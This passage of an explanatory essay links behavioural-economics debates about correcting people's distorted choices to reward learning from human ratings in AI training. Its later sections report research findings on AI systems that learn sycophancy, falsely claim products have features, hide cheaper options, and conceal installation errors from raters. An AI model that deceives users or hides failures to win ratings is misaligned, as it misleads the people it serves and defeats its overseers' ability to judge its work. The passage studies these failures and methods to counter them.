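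Oprea cites studies in which probability weighting and the Allais paradox weakened or disappeared with experience. But people who learn the odds by sampling tend to underweight rare events, so experience can replace one distortion with another. When it does, their later choices are no better a guide to what they want than their earlier ones.

The test is also more informative when a distortion shrinks than when it persists. Ruth has eaten leftovers for years, and if she still halves their value at the office door, she may have a self-control problem that no description will fix. Even if the distortion shrinks, the information may have done more than correct her view. A tempting description of the lunch could make it too vivid, though describing both meals equally reduces that risk. She might also acquire a taste for the lunch by trying it, which the assistant can check by stopping the descriptions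 and seeing whether she goes back to her old habits.

A person's doubts are another clue. In Enke and Graeber's *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice*, people who were nervous about making mistakes were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient. If Ruth doubts her choice and welcomes a suggestion, the assistant has some reason to think it is helping her get what she wants. Her confidence would be weaker evidence for leaving her alone, because confident people can be wrong.

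### Siding with the person who made the plan

Many economists who study present bias take the person's long-run preferences as the standard and treat the extra weight on the present as an error, without first requiring such a test. In the discount function, they set c to 1 and keep γ. On this view, the gym visitor who pays and then goes home would be better off exercising.

One argument for this standard is that she holds the long-run view on every day before the visit and departs from it only when the effort is immediate. Another is that some people bind themselves in advance. Someone who pays for an arrangement that will force her to exercise seems to be showing which of her preferences she wants to act on.

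One objection is that the planner may not deserve authority over the person who has to do the exercise. It is easy to plan effort for someone else, and a plan made in comfort may not account for how unpleasant the effort will be. If the visitor goes home because she has remembered how much her knees hurt, her later choice is better informed than her plan.

The perceptual account only partly supports the planner. Suppose k, n and v are all 1, and a patient person can have a reward of 1, or a reward of 1.5 one step later. When the smaller reward is immediate, she sees it accurately but shrinks the larger one by half, so she takes the smaller one 69% of the time. If she chooses ten steps in advance, she shrinks both by nearly the same proportion and picks the larger one 53% of the time. Her distant choices slightly favour the better reward, but she sees both rewards so poorly that the assistant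 can learn almost nothing from a single plan and would have to observe many before relying on them.

Whether someone pays to restrict her own future choices can help distinguish the two explanations. Gabaix and Laibson's patient person reverses her plans as a hyperbolic discounter does, but she never pays for such restrictions, because she expects to judge the outcomes more accurately later and wants to be free to act on what she learns. If Ruth pays to lock her takeaway app, poor foresight alone can't explain it.

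But such payments are rare. Gabaix and Laibson note that markets offer few products whose only purpose is to bind the buyer, and that most experiments find a weak taste for commitment and little or no willingness to pay for it. Enke and colleagues also cite work in which confusion produced an apparent demand for commitment. Naive people, who don't foresee their own reversals, will never ask for help however much they need it, so the assistant can't use their failure to ask as evidence for or against the long-run standard.

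### Ranking only what the choices agree on

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a welfare criterion that doesn't require deciding which of a person's selves is the real one. They count one option as better than another if the person never chooses the other when both are available, whatever the timing, wording or order of the options. If her choice depends on such circumstances, the criterion doesn't rank the two.

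To apply the criterion, suppose Ruth discounts hyperbolically with a k of 1 and makes no random errors, and that an analyst sees her choose between cooking and a takeaway both at the office door and eight days ahead. At the door, the lunch counts for half its value, so she cooks if it is worth more than 5. Eight days ahead, dinner has a weight of 1/9 and the lunch 1/10, so she chooses cooking if the lunch is worth more than 2.8. The criterion ranks cooking higher when the lunch is worth more than 5, the takeaway higher when it is worth less than 2.8, and neither higher between those values.

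Ruth's choices conflict in that middle range, so the criterion gives the assistant no guidance in the cases where it most needs it. Random error makes this worse, because a noisily rational person chooses each option at least occasionally. A strict version of the criterion would therefore rank nothing, and the analyst would have to decide how rare a choice must be before it stops counting.

Bernheim and Rangel propose discarding a choice if there is independent evidence that the person misunderstood her options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look left, step into the road and get hit by a car coming from the right. We can tell that the visitors made a mistake without a theory of their true preferences.

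Critics can object that deciding which choices to discard brings back the judgement that the criterion was meant to avoid. The best reply is that the analyst is now judging whether someone noticed and understood her options, a factual question that experiments can address. Oprea's mirrors provide this kind of evidence by showing which people can't reliably value a set of boxes even when there is no risk. But there is no comparable evidence about Ruth at the office door, where she knows what both meals are like. Unless someone shows that she is confused, Bernheim and Rangel's approach leaves the conflict unresolved.

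### Is there an undistorted chooser underneath?

Correcting a distortion makes sense only if the person has undistorted preferences underneath it. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argue that behavioural economists have taken this for granted. They say the usual approach treats a human being as a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that makes errors. The economist then tries to correct for the errors and recover what the inner agent wants. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden object that psychology gives no reason to think this agent exists.

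"Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent" (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a cafeteria where people tend to take whatever is at the front. A customer with unlimited attention, knowledge, reasoning power and self-control may still feel more like cake when the cake is in front of him and more like fruit when the fruit is. He hasn't overlooked anything or made an error of logic, so removing every limitation need not produce a preference that is independent of the display.

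This is a serious problem for inverse reinforcement learning, which usually models perceived value as a fixed reward distorted by delay, probability and vividness. If the smell of the takeaway raises its perceived value from 3.5 to 5.5, such a model treats 3.5 as what Ruth wants and the other 2 as distortion. On Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden's view, she may just want it more when she can smell it. A learner could still fit her behaviour well with a reward of 3.5 and a weight for the smell, but that wouldn't show that the 3.5 described anything about her.

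The objection is weaker where there is an independent standard. Oprea's mirror is worth $22.50 whatever the participant feels about it, and the driver heading for the pothole would want to know how deep it is. In such cases, the corrected choice is the one the person would make with better information, and the assistant can recognise this without assuming an inner agent. The objection is strongest for distortions that involve appetite and mood, where more information may not change the choice.

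Sugden proposes giving people more opportunities to choose and no longer trying to satisfy preferences they may not have. An assistant that followed this proposal would keep both dinners available and let Ruth decide each evening. That avoids overruling her, but the assistant still has to decide what to do if she doesn't answer and which dinner to show first. If her wishes depend on the display, the assistant influences them by choosing the order.

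### Caution as a legitimate preference

The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a different reason for leaving some apparent distortions alone. Standard theory lets a person decide how much she wants each outcome and how likely she thinks it is, and then requires her to take the average. Buchak argues that a rational person can also decide how much the worse possibilities should count. In her risk-weighted expected utility theory, a gamble with two outcomes has the value

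value = worst outcome + r(p) × (best − worst)

where p is the chance of the better outcome and r is the person's own attitude to risk. If r(p) equals p, this is the ordinary average. If r(p) is smaller than p, she gives less weight to the chance of doing better than the worst case.

This can make sense of the Allais paradox. Suppose each dollar matters equally to someone and her r(p) is p^1.25. She values $2,400 for certain at 2,400. The gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing has the value

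2,400 × r(0.99) + 100 × r(0.33) = 2,395

so she takes the certain payment. In the other choice, she values a 33% chance of $2,500 at 625 and a 34% chance of $2,400 at 623, so she takes the larger prize. These are the choices most people make. An assistant that treated her caution as an error would take the first gamble on her behalf because it pays $9 more on average. Buchak would say that it had ignored something she cares about.

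Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, answers critics of the theory's treatment of the Allais choices and of Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss. Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg, for example, point out that people face further risks after winning any prize, such as $2,400. Once these risks are included, the theory may no longer recommend the choices it was meant to defend.

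To see how guaranteed losses can arise, suppose r(p) is p², and a person owns two tickets, one that pays 100 if a coin lands heads and one that pays 100 if the same coin lands tails. She values each ticket on its own at 25. If she sells each for 26, she gives up a certain 100 for 52. A defender of the theory can reply that she should consider the tickets together. Selling one would leave her with 26 for certain and an even chance of another 100, which she values at 51, less than the certain 100 she has now, so she would refuse to sell. But an assistant that knew her r and applied it to one decision at a time would make this mistake for her.

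Buchak's argument defends probability weighting only when people are consistently cautious, or consistently bold, about the outcomes they end up with. In Oprea's experiment, people's attitudes to risk reversed when the experimenter described the payments as losses instead of gains, even though an initial payment covered those losses. That reversal seems unlikely to express a considered view about risk.

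Some evidence also suggests that people don't want the attitudes they display. Oprea cites two studies in which people endorsed the principles of standard theory but didn't follow them when choosing between lotteries. A defender of Buchak can answer that people easily agree with an abstract principle before they see what it requires. An assistant could show the person the two Allais choices side by side, explain the conflict and let her revise either one. If she changes one, the assistant has learned which choice was the mistake. If she understands the conflict and keeps both, the assistant has no good reason to override her for the sake of $9.

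## Does the problem carry over to AI trained on human comparisons?

Suppose Ruth asks a chatbot why her dinners keep burning. Its developers may have trained it by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a rater reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The developers infer a reward from many such choices by fitting a reward model, usually a neural network, then train the chatbot to give answers that score highly.

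### The rater's choice formula

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards for two answers, then

P(rater picks A) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

This is the noisily rational model for two options, with β set to 1, so it has the same weakness here as with Ruth's dinners. The rater chooses by the value they perceive while reading, but the benefit comes later and usually goes to someone else.

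Suppose answer A tells Ruth that her thermostat is certainly faulty and that she should turn the dial down, and adds a story about a family whose kitchen caught fire. Answer B explains that several faults could be to blame and suggests checking the oven with a cheap thermometer for a week. Over the next few months, A would be worth 1 to Ruth and B would be worth 3. But the raters halve B's value because its benefits are a week away, and triple A's value because of its confident tone and the story about the fire. They therefore see A as worth 3 and B as worth 1.5, and pick A 82% of the time. The reward model then scores A 1.5 higher than B, when it should score A 2 lower.

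Training can then make the bias stronger. RLHF usually rewards high-scoring answers but penalises the chatbot for moving too far from how it originally behaved. Under this arrangement, the best policy is

new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(κ × reward)

where κ sets how hard the training pushes. If the chatbot originally gave A and B equally often, it will give A 82% of the time when κ is 1 and 99% of the time when κ is 3.

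Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this formula to study chatbots that agree with a user's false beliefs. They prove that gentle training makes agreement more common if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. With harder training, a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can make agreement more common even if correcting answers have the higher average. The effect is small if the original model almost never agrees with false beliefs, because training then has little to amplify. In their experiments, agreeing answers often received higher rewards than correcting ones, and the gap changed the model's behaviour in every configuration they tested.

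### Asking raters after the consequences

One way to stop raters undervaluing later benefits is to ask for their judgment later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) use a language model to simulate what happens after a conversation, and they show the rater the result before she judges the conversation. The simulator doesn't have to see the conversation, so a chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome of a purchase by making the customer too optimistic about it.

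The researchers tested this with a shopping chatbot. A customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and is choosing among three. Only the chatbot knows which ones have the feature. The customer scores 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if she buys something without the feature. Otherwise her score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid, so paying $1,860 when another suitable television costs $1,438 scores 0.77.

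A large language model played the customer and supplied 10,000 comparisons for training. When the simulated customer judged each conversation as soon as it ended, one of the trained chatbots achieved an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the customers' true score was −0.71. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. When the simulated customer learned whether her purchase met her needs before judging the conversation, satisfaction fell to 0.41, but the true score rose to 0.18.

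The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of two chatbots, which differed only in this part of their training.

| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People couldn't tell the two apart when the conversation ended, which is when RLHF usually asks for a judgement.

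The chatbot had given these customers false beliefs about what they were buying, which is a different problem from discounting the future too steeply. Hindsight should also help with steep discounting, since a rater has no reason to discount a benefit that has already arrived, but the experiment didn't test this. It would help only with consequences that arrive before she judges. Liang and colleagues give a limit on how much the consequences after that point can add to the difference between two answers. If each day's reward is between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the limit is 4.3 when the rater sees a week of consequences and 0.4 when she sees a month.

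Ratings also depend on what the rater learns about the alternatives. The simulated customers usually learned only about the product they had bought, so a chatbot could still get a good rating by hiding a better one. One chatbot trained on ratings given in hindsight told a customer that a $950 dishwasher was the only suitable one, when another cost $770.

Chance can also distort ratings. If Ruth follows good advice and has a kitchen fire anyway, a rater who sees only that outcome may mark the advice down. Showing the rater many simulated outcomes would make this less likely, but people tend to underweight rare events when they learn the odds from samples, so the rater might then take the risk of fire too lightly.

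The training data also came from a simulated customer. Liang and colleagues compared its choices with people's in ten scenarios, with 30 people in each, and it preferred the same shop as the majority every time. This agreement is reassuring about shopping, but ten scenarios can't show that a language model has people's distortions in general.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

A rater can also misjudge an answer because she can't see how the AI produced it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study this with an assistant that installs software and leaves a log for the rater to read. In their model, she is noisily rational, but she compares the values she expects after reading each log:

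P(rater prefers log 1) = σ(β × (expected value given log 1 − expected value given log 2))

Here σ(x) is 1/(1 + exp(−x)), which turns a difference in value into a probability.

Suppose an installation succeeds half the time, and a success is worth 6. A failure is worth −2 if the log shows the error, and −3 if the assistant has hidden it, because the user then has to find the fault herself. On average, an attempt is worth 2 with normal logging and 1.5 with hidden errors, so hiding them is worse. But when the log is silent, the rater thinks there is a 90% chance that the assistant never tried, which would be worth 0, and a 10% chance that it hid a failure. The rater therefore values a silent log at −0.3, which is better than the −2 for a visible error, so training teaches the assistant to hide its errors. Training would stop doing this only if the rater thought the chance of a hidden failure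 was more than two thirds.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. Too much suspicion causes a different problem, which they call overjustification. If a successful installation normally leaves no message, a suspicious rater may assume the assistant did nothing, so it learns to print a long log she would rather not read. They prove that if what a rater sees depends only on what happened, a policy that looks best to her but isn't actually the best must have at least one of these two faults.

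They also tried to correct the inference by giving the learner the rater's exact beliefs. In four small simulated cases, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, and the corrected version found it in three. In the fourth, a successful installation looked the same to the rater whether or not the assistant had been set to hide errors, so the learner couldn't infer from her choices how much she disliked the hiding. One of the three successes had the same ambiguity, and the researchers attributed that success to luck.

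They prove that, if no such ambiguity remains, a small error in the learner's account of the rater's beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values. Hong and colleagues' guarantee also applied only when the behaviour identified a single reward. In practice, a developer would have to find out what each rater believes when reading a silent log, and the simulations did not include that step.

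### What raters favour

Real raters have measurable biases, though many of them are modest. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that choosing the longer answer every time would match 57.1% of people's choices in Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, and 57.7% in PRISM, another collection of comparisons. In the comparisons that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines, the chosen answers averaged 956 characters and the rejected ones 940.

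A preference for longer answers can be reasonable, because longer answers often contain more. In the comparisons behind *JudgmentBench* (2026), the answer designed to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs. People picked it only 66.9% of the time, so they weren't choosing by length alone.

A modest bias in the ratings can become a large one after training. Suppose two answers are equally useful, but raters choose the longer one 57.1% of the time. The reward model gives it an advantage of log(57.1/42.9), or 0.29. If the chatbot originally gave both equally often and κ is 10, it will end up giving the longer answer 95% of the time. Training often stops short of this theoretical optimum, so the real effect may be smaller. But *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) suggests that reward models may themselves exaggerate subtle patterns in the ratings.

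Raters also favour familiar text. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) calls this typicality bias and reports it in several sets of human preferences. According to the summary in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), raters tend to prefer answers that are more probable under a base model (one trained only to predict text), even when the answers are equally correct. A reward model that fitted the raters perfectly would have the same bias.

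To see what the preference does, suppose three jokes are equally funny and the chatbot originally tells them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If raters add a bonus of α × log(original probability) to each joke, then

new probability ∝ (original probability)^(1 + κα)

When κα is 2, the chatbot tells the most familiar joke 78% of the time and the least familiar one 5% of the time. Users would hear the same joke repeatedly, although no rater asked for this repetition.

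Familiarity differs from vividness, and the two can have opposite effects, since surprising outcomes tend to attract attention. There is less evidence on vivid or confident answers. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) proposes that raters are more likely to believe a statement if it sounds confident, and that complex language makes a writer seem more knowledgeable. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) includes biases towards confident wording and specific details such as numbers, but it tests AI judges, not people. The tripled value in Ruth's oven example is therefore an illustration, not an estimate.

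There is better evidence that human comparisons favour agreement with the user. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an analysis of existing comparisons in which answers that matched a user's views were more likely to win. The paper also proposes a way to detect whether a rater's choices were affected by her state when she made them. If they were, pooling her comparisons will misrepresent her preferences, just as pooling Ruth's choices from tired weekdays and rested Saturdays misrepresented hers.

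### Building prospect theory into the training

All these methods are meant to infer what people value from their distorted choices. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, introduced in *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024), instead uses prospect theory to define how much a person values an answer, then trains the chatbot to maximise that value. It needs only a label of good or bad for each answer, whereas the usual methods need comparisons between pairs of answers.

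For each answer, the method calculates how far training has changed its probability:

r = log(new probability / original probability)

An answer that has become twice as likely has an r of 0.69. The reference point, z, is the average of r over the answers the chatbot now gives. The value of an answer is then

value of a good answer = λ_good × σ(b × (r − z))

value of a bad answer = λ_bad × σ(b × (z − r))

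and training minimises

loss = average of (λ − value)

where λ is whichever of λ_good and λ_bad applies. Making good answers more likely, or bad ones less likely, therefore reduces the loss. The number b sets how quickly the value levels off as an answer moves away from the reference point.

The reference point and the levelling off come from prospect theory. The method leaves out probability weighting, because people never see the full range of answers a chatbot might give. It replaces the exponent of 0.88 with σ, which is easier to optimise. It can give bad answers more weight than good ones, as loss aversion suggests, but by default it weights them equally. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the best setting usually gave good answers 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of bad ones, so adding loss aversion usually didn't help.

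They compared their method with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which applies the Bradley–Terry formula to pairs of answers without training a separate reward model. DPO worked best for them at a setting that corresponds to a κ of 10, the value in the example about longer answers. With the same starting model and data, KTO scored 53.5% on a set of school mathematics problems and DPO scored 40.0%. On a general knowledge test, the scores were almost equal, at 58.6% and 58.2%. In a separate test, people compared each chatbot's answers with reference answers from a dataset, and preferred KTO's answers 72.9% of the time and DPO's 62.1%. The difference, based on 214 comparisons for each method, was statistically significant. When GPT-4 judged a similar comparison, the difference was smaller and not significant.

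These results don't show that raters value answers as prospect theory describes. Ethayarajh and colleagues themselves say that people almost certainly don't judge text with the value function that describes their choices about money. The mathematics result came from training on computer-generated labels, so the method can't have done well simply by matching the quirks of human raters. Levelling off also helps by limiting the influence of odd labels. When b × (r − z) is 4 or −4, an answer affects the training about a fourteenth as much as one at the reference point. If a rater mistakenly labels a terrible answer as good, that label has little effect, though the same may be true of a correct label that is hard to learn from. Removing the levelling off reduced the mathematics score to 42.0%.

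Building in a distortion also has a different aim from correcting one. Suppose some advice is equally likely to gain Ruth 2 or lose her 1, and the alternative is to do nothing. The advice is worth 0.5 on average, but if losses count 2.25 times as much to her, its perceived value is 1 − 1.125, or −0.125. A learner that corrected for loss aversion would infer the original gains and losses and give the advice, while a chatbot that maximised her perceived value would withhold it. The right choice depends on whether her loss aversion is a mistake or something she would stand by.

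KTO applies its value function to whole answers, not to the gains and losses that follow from them, so it doesn't make even this choice for Ruth. If raters label the confident advice about her oven as good, KTO will make that advice more likely.

Comparing pairs of answers can't supply the missing information either. A rater who prefers B to A may think both are good or both are bad. Adding the same amount to the rewards of both answers doesn't change the rater's choice, but it may turn a loss into a gain. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that, in their model with a fixed reference point, rewards that predict the same choices can therefore imply different values.

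### How much do current systems depend on raters?

The size of the problem depends on how much of a chatbot's training still uses human comparisons, and no firm public figure seems to exist for any of the leading systems. Shapira and colleagues describe fitting a reward to comparisons as standard practice in 2026. They also cite a 2025 report in which OpenAI blamed a decline in a model's behaviour on giving too much weight to short-term preferences. This case shows that the problem can reach a product people use, but not how much it affects the average answer.

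Developers can avoid raters when a computer can check the result, for example by running tests on a program or verifying a proof. A rater's impatience or taste for confident prose then can't affect the reward. The check can still be wrong, but Shapira and colleagues point out that this error lies in how someone specified the task, whereas a biased reward learned from comparisons may accurately reflect what the raters chose. Many of Ruth's questions have no such check. It may take months to find out whether advice about her oven, her savings or her health was any good.

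Another substitute is an AI judge, which may have biases of its own. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people compared 30 pairs of answers, each with one version in plain prose and one with headings and lists. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time. Four of the five AI judges chose it more often than the people did, by 17 to 40 percentage points. The human figure is rough because it comes from only two people, one of whom chose each format equally often, but the larger gaps are hard to explain by chance alone.

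AI judges also tend to prefer text that they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it, according to research reviewed in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026). In the paper's own experiments, further training after a model had learned from general text made the model's writing more predictable but barely changed its preferences as a judge. The preference for predictable text may therefore come mostly from the earlier training, in which case better human comparisons would do little to remove it.

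A developer who replaces raters with AI judges could therefore use far fewer human comparisons and still end up with a more distorted reward. The risk is probably greatest for advice whose benefits come late, because neither a rater nor an AI judge can see those benefits when choosing. It is probably smallest for tasks with a reliable automatic check.
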